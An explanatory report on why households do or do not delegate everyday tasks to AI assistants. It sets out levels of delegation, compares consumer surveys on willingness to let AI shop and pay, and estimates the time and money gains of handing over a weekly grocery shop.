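# Why people do or do not want AI assistants for everyday household tasks

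## What household AI assistants do and what counts as demand

An AI assistant is software that answers requests in ordinary language and may also act for the person who uses it. Household assistants help with chores and small decisions, such as what to eat, what to buy and what music to play, and keep track of what has run out. Companies such as Amazon and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now offer assistants that can plan meals, compare products, fill a grocery basket, place the order and pay for it. People disagree about how many households want this help, partly because they use "want" to mean different things.

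In an ordinary week, a couple with a daughter might do one big food shop, cook five dinners, run low on detergent and put music on while they cook.

Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's online store, can turn a photo of a handwritten list into items in a basket, according to Amazon. It can also add items from past orders when a customer asks for, say, their usual cleaning products. Alexa+, the company's voice assistant for the home, can order food from Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods Market.

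AI assistants can help plan dinners for a family with different diets. Amazon (2025) advertises Alexa+ with a family in which one parent loves pizza, the other avoids gluten and the daughter is vegetarian. Someone describes everybody's diet once, and the assistant suggests suitable recipes or restaurants. Other assistants, called AI agents, can carry out several steps on their own, including the shopping. When OpenAI launched a web-browsing agent in July 2025, one of its sample requests was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients (MacRumors, 2025).

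The Scheduled Actions feature of Alexa for Shopping adds staples such as detergent, paper towels and pet food to a customer's basket on a recurring schedule, and the customer reviews the basket and checks out. A cook with wet hands can ask Alexa+ to play something from Amazon Music, Spotify or Apple Music, or to recommend music that won't drown out conversation at a dinner party.

Most of this information comes from the makers, who describe their products at their best. A Consumer Reports reviewer who used Alexa+ at home with family for some months found it much better than the old Alexa but still "far from perfect", with occasional odd glitches.

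### Four levels of help

The family gets quite different sorts of help over the week. What separates them is how much the person still does before something happens.

- The assistant advises. It compares detergents or suggests a recipe, and the person chooses, buys and cooks.
- The assistant prepares. It fills the basket or drafts the five dinners. The person changes whatever looks wrong and places the order.
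- The assistant acts after approval. It finds the detergent and completes the purchase, but only once the person has agreed to that purchase.
- The assistant decides and acts alone. It buys the detergent when its instructions allow, within whatever limits the person set beforehand, and the person may first hear of it from the receipt.

Delegation means that the assistant carries out the task, so an assistant that acts only after a person approves meets the minimum for delegation. "Bounded autonomy" often refers to an arrangement in which the assistant does most of the work and the person approves the important steps.

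Amazon's shopping assistant offers all four levels. It gives advice by comparing items side by side and showing up to a year of price history. It also prepares baskets. When a customer approves an item from another retailer's store with the Buy For Me button, Amazon completes the purchase there. A customer can also tell the assistant to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and it will watch the price and pay with the default card. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) makes the same distinction between this last feature, Auto-Buy, and Scheduled Actions, which leave the basket for the customer to review.

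Preparing a task and acting after approval can look similar, since each may require only a single tap from the person. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, acts after approval. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves them with a face or fingerprint check. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. OpenAI expects users in time to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That would move the wallet up to deciding and acting alone.

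How much an assistant decides alone depends on what the instruction leaves open. Someone who sets a target price for a particular pair of headphones has already chosen the product, the shop and the most they will pay, so the assistant decides only the date. Someone who asks an assistant to keep the house in detergent for under $15 a month leaves open the brand, size and seller as well as the date. "Sort out dinner this week" leaves open nearly everything. Consent to the headphone purchase therefore shouldn't be treated as consent to having an assistant plan dinners.

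Music is the exception. When the cook asks for something cheerful, the assistant picks a song and plays it without asking for approval. That is the highest level of help on the list, but few people would think of it as a great act of trust. They can skip a bad song immediately, whereas a bad grocery order affects them all week.

### Products and prices

As of December 2026, four kinds of AI assistant help with household tasks. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, including recipes and washing machines. Retailers' assistants, such as Alexa for Shopping, work inside one company's store and can use the customer's past orders there. Voice assistants in the home run on speakers, screens and televisions. Alexa+ is the main example, and Amazon says there are over 600 million Alexa devices worldwide. Agents carry out a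 task across whichever websites it requires. OpenAI's version, called dots, can keep working after the user closes the app. Examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, and noticing that a recently bought television is now $300 cheaper and starting a refund request once the owner approves.

These kinds of assistant overlap, so the price list is less tidy than the list of kinds. Dots are part of ChatGPT, and Amazon has built Alexa+ into its store. OpenAI gave the prices of its Go and Plus plans in January 2026, and its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* covers the more expensive plans. The Alexa+ terms are those Amazon (2026) has applied since February.

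| Product | What the user gets | US price |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free | General chatbot with usage limits | Nothing |
| ChatGPT Go | The chatbot with higher limits | $8 a month |
| ChatGPT Plus | The chatbot, plus dots | $20 a month |
| ChatGPT Pro | The same with more usage and stronger models | $100, $200 or $500 a month |
| Alexa for Shopping | Assistant inside Amazon's store | Nothing |
| Alexa+ chat | Text chat with usage limits | Nothing |
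| Alexa+ | Full assistant on all devices, for the whole household | $19.99 a month, or no extra charge with Amazon Prime |

Anyone with an Amazon account can use Alexa for Shopping, without a Prime membership, an Echo speaker or the Alexa app (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Agents that work across sites were expensive until very recently. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 only for Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a small launch would help the company learn how people used it. On 2 December OpenAI added dots to the $20 Plus plan at no extra cost, and opened ChatGPT Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States. The use of such agents in the autumn therefore reflects demand for a product that cost at least $100 a month.

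Besides price, company policies and location limit what people can do with AI assistants. According to Constantin's report, Amazon stops outside agents from buying in its store, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. A family that buys its detergent from Amazon therefore cannot have an outside agent order it, however capable the agent is. Alexa+ is fully available only in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries, and ChatGPT Wallet works only for American subscribers with American cards.

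Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month on its own. A Prime membership, which includes Alexa+ along with free delivery, video and music, costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year, according to Amazon. A customer who bought Alexa+ alone would pay five dollars more each month and get less. GeekWire interprets the $19.99 price more as a way to put a value on what Prime members get free than as a serious attempt to win separate subscribers. That seems right, so neither a low number of separate subscriptions nor a high number of Prime members would show how much people value Alexa+.

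### Four signs of demand

The weakest sign that people want a product is stated interest: they tell a survey that they would use it, or would allow it to do something. Trial is stronger, because the person has actually used the product at least once. Repeat use, meaning that the person goes on using it after the first try, is stronger again. Payment comes last, since the person gives up money for it. Each sign generally costs the person more than the one before, which is why it counts for more. (Willingness to pay is a slightly different idea. It means the most a person would give for a service, and the price they do pay only sets a minimum.)

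The mother in the family above might show the first of these signs and none of the others. When a pollster asks whether she would use an assistant that plans the family's dinners, she sincerely says yes, because she is tired of thinking about dinner at five o'clock. She already has Alexa+ through Prime. But on Sunday evening she would have to explain the gluten restriction, list the vegetables her daughter refuses to eat, read five suggestions and compare the ingredients with what is in the freezer. Instead, she cooks the same five dinners as last week. She never tries the assistant, let alone returns to it or pays for it.

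She answered the pollster honestly, but the question was only about having her dinners planned, and the product on offer also required a good part of her Sunday evening. We can't tell from her yes whether she would use an assistant that needed less explaining or find some other reason to keep planning dinner herself. Surveys of what people would hand over have this problem throughout.

The stronger signs of demand are also hard to interpret. Amazon reports that tens of millions of people joined the Early Access programme for Alexa+, but Consumer Reports explains that buyers of the latest Echo devices received access automatically, so not everyone chose to join. Amazon also says that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as before. This is better evidence because it suggests repeat use, but Amazon did not break the figure down by task. The extra interactions may be questions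 about the weather or general facts rather than help with household tasks.

Payment is the hardest sign of demand to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that nearly 100 million people were paying for it at the end of September, or roughly one in twelve weekly users. The others may still value it, since the free version may already do all they need. The number of paying users is also weak evidence of household demand, because people subscribe to write code, finish essays and do office work, and some may never have used it for a household task.

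For household tasks, repeat use is usually the most informative sign of demand in practice, though payment is the stronger sign in principle. Companies rarely sell dinner planning or detergent ordering separately, so people seldom have a price to accept or refuse, but they can choose whether to hand over the same task again next week. The most useful evidence would count repeat use separately for each task and level of help, because a person who asks for recipe ideas every Sunday may still never let an assistant place the order.

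### The dispute

Some people think ordinary households do not want to automate their lives, and that the industry has mistaken its own tastes for everyone else's. Others think the demand is latent and will appear only once a good, affordable product exists. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) gives a hopeful version of the second view, in which people hand over boring, routine tasks and spend the time on more interesting ones, though it also advises anyone who deeply distrusts digital tools to wait. OpenAI has sided with the second view by building a wallet that asks for approval every time while expecting users to want less of that later.

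Under both views, few people today would let an assistant run the household, so low use alone can't show which view is right. If the latent-demand view is right, people who now ask only for advice should start handing over whole tasks as assistants get cheaper, make fewer mistakes and need less explaining; if the other view is right, they should keep asking for advice and doing the tasks themselves. The fall in the price of dots from $100 to $20 a month, which began on 2 December, is a small early test.

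## What people say they would hand over, and why surveys disagree

Most evidence about what households would hand over to an AI assistant comes from surveys, which measure stated interest, the weakest sign of demand. Different surveys put the share of Americans who would accept an assistant that shops for them at 8%, 30% and 80%. Most of that spread comes from how companies word their questions and calculate their percentages.

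### Forty-five tasks put to the same people

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about tasks at home, at work and elsewhere. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant judged one random scenario from every area. Participants imagined that an AI system could do the whole task, then said how much of it they would want the system to do: none (0), a little (1), a moderate amount (2), a lot (3) or the entire amount (4). They also named a price for an automated version, both as a one-time service and as a monthly subscription.

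| Area of life | Average automation wanted (0–4) | Median price, once | Median price, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 | $3 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 | $5 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 | $5 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 | $5 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 | $5 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 | $8.99 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 | $5 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 | $5 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 | $2 |

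The averages for every area except mental health are close to "a moderate amount", but individual answers vary far more. Across all areas, 16% of answers were "none" and 15% were "the entire amount". In personal finance, the average was 2.07, but 19% wanted no automation and 17% wanted the AI to do everything.

The household average needs particular care because it combines five different tasks: finding or inventing recipes, adjusting the lights and heating, planning small repairs, checking for gas leaks, fires or intruders, and finding music, films or television to suit one's taste. Someone who wants a machine to watch for gas leaks but wants to choose films personally would come out, on average, as wanting a moderate amount of automation. Nobody judged a shopping or ordering task. The closest were booking flights and hotels, under travel, and cancelling or renewing subscriptions, under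 personal finance. Each task drew fewer than 60 answers, too few for a reliable comparison of, say, recipes with music.

The participants also probably liked AI more than most people do. All had used it before, 62% had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and 54% used chatbots such as ChatGPT every day. Slightly more than half were under 35. Wheeler and colleagues found some through their own contacts and others on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Overall interest is therefore probably lower among the general public than in this survey. The ranking of the nine areas is more reliable, since the same people judged all of them.

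### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to the answers while holding the others constant. Trust in the AI mattered most. Each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with 0.47 more points on the automation scale, so someone who trusted the AI completely wanted almost two points more than someone who did not trust it at all, which is nearly the difference between "a little" and "a lot".

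Other factors had smaller effects. People wanted more automation if they were more willing to let the AI lead in a team with a human (0.20 points per step), if they had already used AI for that task (0.16) and if they more strongly expected to save money (0.07 per step). They wanted less if they worried more that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (0.08 per step), but the most worried people wanted only about 0.3 points less than those with no such worry.

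Asking people how far they trust an AI to complete a task is nearly the same as asking how much of the task they would give it. The strong link between the two is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't explain why some people trust the AI and others don't. The link with earlier use is also ambiguous. People may want more help once they have tried AI, as the latent-demand view predicts, or those who were already keen may have been the first to try it.

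Privacy concerns had no separate link with people's answers about automation once the regression controlled for the other factors, including trust. Privacy could still matter, because if worries about data make people trust an assistant less, controlling for trust removes that effect from the estimate.

People would not pay the most for the help they wanted most. Travel was the area where they wanted the most automation, yet they would pay only $3 a month for it. For a household task, the median was $10 once or $5 a month. Across all areas, about 30% of the monthly answers were zero. People who trusted the AI or wanted more automation were more likely to pay something, but they did not name higher prices than others who would pay. People who expected greater savings were more likely to pay and also named higher prices. The $5 median for a household task is below the $20 a month that ChatGPT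 Plus costs, but a subscription covers many tasks, so the two prices are not directly comparable.

### Do people ask for the final say?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude, mostly from written answers, that people prefer bounded autonomy. Everyone who wanted at least a little automation described how the AI should do the task, and one researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers by content. An answer could go into several categories.

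People asked for help, such as suggestions, explanations or reminders, in 66.2% of the answers. They asked the AI to do the task for them in 48.0%, and 25.6% contained both requests. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. One participant wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

This only weakly supports the conclusion. The quarter of answers that ask for both help and execution come closest to it, but asking for both does not mean asking for a final say. By subtraction, about 41% asked for help without execution and 22% for execution without help. The most common request was for something like advice, the lowest of the four levels of help.

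People seldom write down what they take for granted. A person who asks for five dinner ideas, for example, assumes that they may ignore all five. The participants also trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI alone (3.43 against 3.02 on a five-step scale), and about as much as a human worker. But wanting to share a task is different from wanting to approve its important steps, and the questionnaire had no direct question about approval. Several companies have asked shoppers about approval, and their surveys give better evidence for bounded autonomy than this one does.

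### Seven commercial surveys

Two of these surveys, both conducted in January 2026, appear to contradict each other. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) found that at most 11% of American consumers would let AI make a purchase decision, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Accenture, found that 74% of consumers would let an AI agent handle routine tasks.

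A single survey can also produce very different headlines. Omnisend's *80% of U.S. Shoppers Okay with AI Completing Online Purchases* (2026) puts its main result in the title, while Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* covers the same 1,072 shoppers and leads with the 8.29% who were fully comfortable with the idea. PYMNTS, a publisher of payments news and research, reports different levels of interest from surveys a few weeks apart, with 30% in *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* and 69% in *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026). Actual use is lower, and Radial's *Survey Finds 58% of Consumers Are Open to Using an AI Agent* reports that only 6% had ordered anything through an AI agent. The polling company Ipsos asked the most detailed questions, and Wilson's *Shopping with AI* (2026) gives the results for 13 separate shopping tasks.

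| Survey and the company's business | Sample and date | What people said | Percentage of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, advice for marketers | 322 US consumers, January 2026 | Would let AI decide on a low-stakes purchase: 11% at most. Would let it narrow the choice of household supplies: 31% | Everyone |
| Wright and colleagues for Accenture, consultancy | 25,590 people in 16 countries, January 2026 | Would give an agent set tasks: 74%. Would let it choose, then approve payment: 32%. Would let it choose and buy alone: 9% | Everyone |
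| PYMNTS, payments news and research | 2,113 US adults, October (apparently 2025) | Would be interested in an autonomous assistant for some everyday planning: 30% | Everyone |
| PYMNTS, as above | 2,299 US adults, November–December 2025 | At least somewhat interested in an agent for groceries and meal planning: 69% | People open to AI for at least one routine task |
| Omnisend, email marketing | 1,072 US shoppers, January 2026 | Comfortable with AI completing purchases: 8.29% fully, 80% in some form | Everyone |
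| Radial, deliveries for online shops | Two surveys of 1,000 US adults, December 2025 and January 2026 | Open to ordering through an AI assistant: 58%. Have done so: 6% | Everyone |
| Wilson for Ipsos, polling | 7,954 people in 15 countries, March 2026 | Have had AI buy things automatically: 9%. Would consider it: 24% | People who know of AI tools |

### "Decide for me" and "help while I decide"

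The Gartner and Accenture surveys have similar results when their questions match. In the Accenture survey, Wright and colleagues asked about several levels of help. They found that 74% would give an agent specific instructions, such as to reorder something, renew a subscription or return a pair of shoes, while 32% would let it pick a product within a budget, then check its choice before paying. Only 9% would let it choose and pay alone, which is close to Gartner's 11%.

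People's willingness to use a shopping agent depends far more on how much freedom it has than on what it buys. Accenture grouped purchases into five types, including travel, groceries and recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts. Depending on the type, between 69% and 79% of people would give an agent set tasks, and between 7% and 12.5% would let it buy on its own. People were most willing to hand over recurring services at every level of freedom.

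Radial's 58% also covers several levels of help. When asked how much freedom they would give an AI agent, 34% said it could act only if they approved each action, 23% wanted only suggestions, and 21% did not want it to act for them at all. That leaves at most 22% for anything more permissive. In the Omnisend survey, 29% wanted final approval, 22% would allow only small purchases, and 29% were mostly or fully comfortable. Counting all three groups gives 80%, while counting only the fully comfortable gives 8%.

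The surveys agree fairly well about the extremes of delegation. Around one person in ten would let an assistant choose and buy with no check, and about a third want to approve what it chooses or does. The case for bounded autonomy is strongest here. A survey for the card company Visa found a higher share, 27%, comfortable with AI spending money without limits, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa*, though six in ten of its respondents would not let AI spend any amount without their approval.

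Advice is much more popular, but the figure depends on what the advice is about. Wilson reports that 27% of people who know of AI tools have used them to research products and another 43% would consider it. Gartner found that only 31% of respondents would let AI narrow their choice of household supplies. The lower figure is plausible because few people need help choosing products like washing-up liquid.

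The Ipsos results also show that people's willingness depends on more than the level of help. Only 33% have let AI buy things automatically or would consider it, but 54% are open to AI that watches a price and buys when it drops. In both cases the assistant pays without asking again, but it usually has much less to decide when it is waiting for a lower price, as when Amazon's Auto-Buy waits for headphones to get cheaper.

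Some 38% of people would not use AI to write a shopping list, more than the 35% who refuse automatic buying at a lower price. A bad list does almost no harm, so fear of losing control can't be the main reason. More likely, many people find a list easy enough to write themselves, or keep it in their heads.

### The missing part of the percentage

PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* explains that the 69% is a share of the adults who were open to an AI assistant for at least one routine task. Nearly seven in ten adults were, so the 69% amounts to about 48% of all adults, which matches the share of consumers that PYMNTS's *AI Shopping Agents Put New Pressure on Payments Companies* gives for the same tasks. PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, however, presents the 69% as a share of all American adults.

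PYMNTS does not say that one number comes from the other, but its gift-buying figures fit the same pattern, at 63% of the interested group and 44% of consumers. The true share for groceries and meals is therefore almost certainly about half of adults.

Even 48% is well above the 30% from October. The wording probably explains much of the remaining gap, because it is easier to be somewhat interested in a good idea than to let software do the shopping. In the later survey, PYMNTS described an assistant that watches over a household, notices what it needs and deals with it, and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat" interested. In October, it asked which tasks people would let an autonomous assistant perform.

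Wilson's report can mislead in a similar way. It states that 48% of people would allow AI purchases under $50 without approval, but that is 48% of the 557 Americans who had already said they would let AI buy things depending on the product or cost. Practical Ecommerce gives 1,500 as the full sample of what appears to be the same Ipsos poll. If it is the same poll, about 18% of American adults would allow such purchases.

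The 48% figure is also ambiguous. It combines people who chose "under $10" with those who chose "$10–49". If these were upper limits, as Wilson's description suggests, people with higher limits would also allow a $20 purchase, and the 48% would be the more cautious half of the group.

### Imagined assistants and willing respondents

People answer these questions about an assistant they have to imagine, as the mother who said yes to having her dinners planned did. Wheeler and colleagues told participants to suppose that the AI could do the task completely. Imagining an assistant that makes no mistakes, such as ordering the wrong detergent, makes people more willing to hand over tasks. Lack of experience may also make them less willing, because some people refuse a thing they have never seen work. The surveys alone can't show which effect is stronger.

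Radial's gap between 58% and 6% therefore proves little by itself. Its surveys took place in December 2025 and January 2026, when few Americans could easily order through an assistant.

Results also depend on who is surveyed. Ipsos counted only people who know of AI tools, and Omnisend only online shoppers. Answers vary even more by country. In the Ipsos survey, 66% of people in China and 60% in India had used or would consider automatic buying, compared with about 32% in the United States, 17% in France, and 16% in Japan and Canada. An average over 15 or 16 countries hides these differences.

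According to McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy*, 47% of Europeans are uncomfortable with letting AI manage recurring purchases, while 56% are comfortable with AI that suggests options and leaves the decision to them.

### What the companies have to sell

The companies that pay for these surveys all have something to gain from them, though not always from finding that many people would hand over tasks. Gartner tells marketers to spend on research and comparison tools before shopping agents. Accenture, which sells advice on adopting AI, concludes that almost no company is ready for the changes ahead. Radial, which delivers parcels, finds that the success of AI shopping depends on reliable delivery. PYMNTS finds that people want banks, digital wallets and card networks to back the assistant.

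The main risk with these company surveys is the choice of headline rather than invented data, as Accenture's report shows. Besides the 74% who would give an agent set tasks, it reports a separate figure, also 74%, for people who would rather rely on an AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. The second figure is weak evidence of trust, because most people don't let their best friend do their shopping either. In the same survey, only 32% would let an agent choose a product, even with a final check.

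Claims about trends need even more caution. Omnisend announced that openness to AI checkouts had risen from 34% to 80% in a year. The 34% comes from its *Two-Thirds of Shoppers Say ‘No’ to AI Shopping Assistants* (2025), in which 66% would refuse to let AI buy for them "even if they get a better deal". By January 2026 the survey offered answers such as final approval or small purchases only, and Omnisend counted all of these as openness. A shopper who has always wanted to approve every purchase could easily have counted as refusing in the earlier survey and as open in the later one.

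Two other Omnisend publications point to a smaller change. Reluctance had already dropped to 32% by July 2025, according to *Nearly 60% of Americans Use Gen AI Tools for Online Shopping* (2025). Public opinion rarely moves by 34 points in five months, so a change in the question is the more likely cause. *Handing shopping over to AI* compares 68% acceptance in 2025 with 74% to 80% in January 2026, depending on the country. If the questions were alike, acceptance still rose by roughly ten points.

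### Age

Young people are more willing to let an assistant act alone, but the size of the difference depends on the question. In an Ipsos poll described by Practical Ecommerce, 27% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 on) would let an AI agent choose and buy a product without approval. Among Generation X (born from 1965 to 1980) and the younger baby boomers, 4% would.

YouGov, another polling company, found almost no gap between age groups below about sixty. According to EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials*, 47% of Generation Z, 48% of millennials and 45% of Generation X were at least somewhat likely to let AI agents buy things for them, compared with 33% of baby boomers. These likely users included people who would still want to approve purchases, with 28% saying they would need to approve a purchase of any amount. Middle-aged people seem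 to want help with buying about as much as young people do, and differ mainly in wanting to check purchases first.

In the international Ipsos survey, regular use of AI falls with age, from 43% of Generation Z to 38% of millennials, 29% of Generation X and 18% of baby boomers. Even in Generation Z, 48% refuse automatic buying outright, and that share rises less steeply with age, to 69% of baby boomers.

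These figures can't show whether today's young people will stay as relaxed when they are older. Generation Z adults are under 30, and many have not yet had to feed a family on a budget every week. They may have fewer household tasks to hand over than the people in their forties and fifties who would want to check each order.

### What people already use assistants for

Records of use show what people do with a real assistant rather than an imagined one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses conversations on a large scale. More than 70% of them had nothing to do with work, as Wheeler and colleagues report, and the main uses were practical guidance, looking for information and help with writing. But "practical guidance" could cover a recipe, a training plan or a leaking tap, so the 70% doesn't measure demand for household help. Omnisend dates the launch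 of checkout inside ChatGPT to late September 2025, so earlier conversations would mostly show people asking for advice, even if they wanted to delegate the task.

Newer figures rely on what people remember. In McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist*, 68% of 4,008 American consumers said in February 2026 that they had used an AI tool in the previous three months. Of those users, 38% had used one to research general topics, 19% to discover or decide on brands, products or services, and 16% to plan and organise tasks.

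If 19% of users means about 13% of all consumers, McKinsey found much less AI shopping than other companies did. Among Americans who know of AI tools, 26% told Ipsos they had used AI to research products, and 47% of American shoppers surveyed by Omnisend said they had used it to research and compare products. McKinsey asked about all kinds of AI use over three months, while Omnisend asked about six months and listed shopping tasks one by one, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

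Some of the differences are too large for faulty memory to explain. In Omnisend's survey, 38% of Americans said they had completed a purchase inside ChatGPT, while Radial found at about the same time that only 6% had ever ordered through an AI assistant. Buying inside ChatGPT is one way of ordering through an assistant, so the first share cannot be larger than the second in the same population. Perhaps Omnisend's respondents counted purchases they made on a shop's own website after following a link from ChatGPT. Sales records are a better guide to how much people buy through chatbots.

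## When handing over a task is worth its cost

Many more Americans say they would let an AI assistant place an order than have ever let one do it. The time it takes to use an assistant could explain part of that gap. One that saves ten minutes but takes twelve to instruct and check isn't worth using, even for someone willing to use one.

### Time has a price

Counting time as part of a task's cost goes back to the economist Gary Becker. *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker, 1965) described the household as a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its members' own time to produce the things they want. The full cost of dinner, for example, is the price of the groceries plus the value of the time spent cooking.

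Suppose a cook values an hour at $15. A home-made dinner with $10 of ingredients and 50 minutes of cooking then costs $22.50, including the cook's time, while a $20 takeaway that needs five minutes costs $21.25. For a cook who values an hour at $10, the home-made dinner is cheaper, at $18.33 against $20.83.

Becker put the household's limits into one equation:

Σpᵢxᵢ + wΣTᵢ = V + wT

Here pᵢ and xᵢ are the prices and quantities of the goods that go into activity i, Tᵢ is the time it takes, w is hourly earnings, V is income from other sources and T is the total time available. The right-hand side, which Becker calls full income, is what the household would have if its members spent every hour earning money. An hour of cooking uses up w of that income, just as a bag of groceries uses up its price. If hourly pay rises while other income falls enough to compensate, people should shift from activities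 that take a lot of time to those that rely more on bought goods. Pollak, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, writes that virtually all economists still use this model to analyze household time.

Becker's model fits real households imperfectly. Few people can do paid work in a free half-hour on Sunday evening, so their time at home may be worth less to them than their wage, or more in a very full week. Becker also assumes that when the same hour produces two things, its cost can be divided between them. That is hard when an hour of cooking produces both dinner and enjoyment, so it is easier to count the enjoyment separately.

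With that change, Becker's idea gives a sum for any task that a person might hand over:

gain = time saved + mental load relieved − checking cost − expected cost of errors − lost enjoyment − fee

Every term is in dollars. Mental load is the noticing, remembering, planning and deciding that a chore requires. Checking cost covers the time spent instructing the assistant and reviewing its work. The expected cost of errors is an average that includes the times when nothing goes wrong, so a $10 mistake once every ten weeks counts as $1 a week.

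### A weekly grocery shop

The consultancy EY surveyed 1,000 New Zealand consumers for *What's really on AI's shopping list?* and found that they expected AI to save them about 24 minutes on each large grocery shop.

At $15 an hour, 24 minutes are worth $6, and eight minutes of instructing and checking cost $2. Subtracting $1 for errors and $1 for lost enjoyment, since some people like choosing their own tomatoes, leaves $2 a week, or about $9 a month before any fee. This estimate leaves out the value of a lighter mental load. It is more than the $5 a month that the median participant in Wheeler and colleagues' survey offered for an automated household task, but less than half the price of ChatGPT Plus.

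The time saved depends heavily on how long checking takes. If it takes 16 minutes instead of eight, handing over the task saves no time. For a list of 40 items, that is only 24 seconds per item, about enough to notice that the assistant has picked the wrong size of yoghurt and swap it.

| Illustrative case | Time saved | Checking | Errors | Lost enjoyment | Left per week | Left per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
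| 24 minutes saved, 8 checking, $15 an hour | $6.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $9 |
| The same, with 16 minutes of checking | $6.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| The same as the first, at $7.50 an hour | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| The same as the first, at $30 an hour | $12.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $26 |
| One person: 10 minutes saved, 5 checking, $15 an hour | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0.50 | $1.00 | −$0.25 | −$1 |
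| Family of five: 40 minutes saved, 12 checking, $15 an hour | $10.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $17 |

Doubling the value of time triples the gain if the costs of errors and lost enjoyment stay the same. In practice, errors would also cost a busy person somewhat more, because fixing them takes time, such as a drive back to the shop. A quarter of American full-time workers with one job earned $840 a week or less in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). For a 40-hour week, $840 is $21 an hour before tax. At that rate, the gain would be $3.60 a week if people valued their time at home as highly as their pay.

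Household size affects whether handing over the grocery shopping is worthwhile, because a smaller order doesn't take proportionally less time to check. Someone who lives alone still has to open the app, explain what they need that week and look over the result, for a shop that was short to begin with.

Setup also makes the first week much worse than later ones. If the couple with the vegetarian daughter spend half an hour describing everyone's diet and favourite brands, that takes $7.50 worth of their time, and at $2 a week they need nearly four weeks to recover it. A family that gives up after two weeks is worse off than if it had never tried the assistant, even if it would eventually have benefited.

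EY's respondents may have already subtracted checking time from the 24 minutes they expected to save, in which case the basic example should leave $4 a week instead of $2. The 24 minutes is also only an expectation, since nobody timed an actual shop.

The same people wanted to save far more in money than in time. On average they expected a 37% saving before they would let AI influence a large grocery shop. On a $100 bill that is $37, six times the value of the 24 minutes. EY suspects that this partly reflects over-promising about AI and partly a premium for taking a risk. About 53% of respondents worried that AI would encourage them to spend more than they need. The worry is reasonable, because small changes in the bill outweigh the time saved. On a $100 shop, an assistant that raised the bill by 2% would wipe out the $2 gain, and one that cut it by 5% would more than triple it.

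EY also argues that people may value having one less thing to think about more than the minutes saved. Someone would plausibly pay $2 a week to never have to plan Tuesday's dinner again, which would double the gain in the basic example. But EY didn't measure this relief, so the $2 is a guess.

### How much time there is to save

In 2025, about 6,100 people aged 15 and over told American Time Use Survey interviewers by telephone what they had done the day before. The minutes below are converted from the hours in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*.

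| Activity | Minutes a day, everyone | Men | Women | Minutes on days when people do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 34 | 25 | 41 | 55 |
| Cleaning up after meals | 9 | 5 | 13 | 35 |
| Housework, including laundry | 34 | 18 | 49 | 93 |
| Grocery shopping | 7 | 6 | 8 | 47 |
| Household management | 10 | 7 | 13 | 55 |

Cooking, washing up and housework take 76 minutes of the average person's day, and nearly all of it is physical. An assistant can suggest a recipe, but someone still has to cook it. Grocery shopping and household management, which includes paperwork and planning, take about 17 minutes a day, or two hours a week. Even if an assistant saved all of that time and needed no checking, the time would be worth about $30 a week at $15 an hour.

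An assistant can't save all the time spent on grocery shopping. Part of that time goes on walking round a shop and carrying bags, which a delivery service can take over with or without AI. A family that already orders its groceries online has saved that part, and an assistant can only shorten the time spent choosing them. But people who now drive to the shop may start having groceries delivered because an assistant makes ordering easier, which would also save them the journey. Travel for shopping and services of all kinds takes another 16 minutes a day.

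On any given day, 15% of people shop for groceries, so the average person goes about once a week and spends 47 minutes shopping, excluding travel. The 24 minutes that New Zealanders hope to save would be about half of that.

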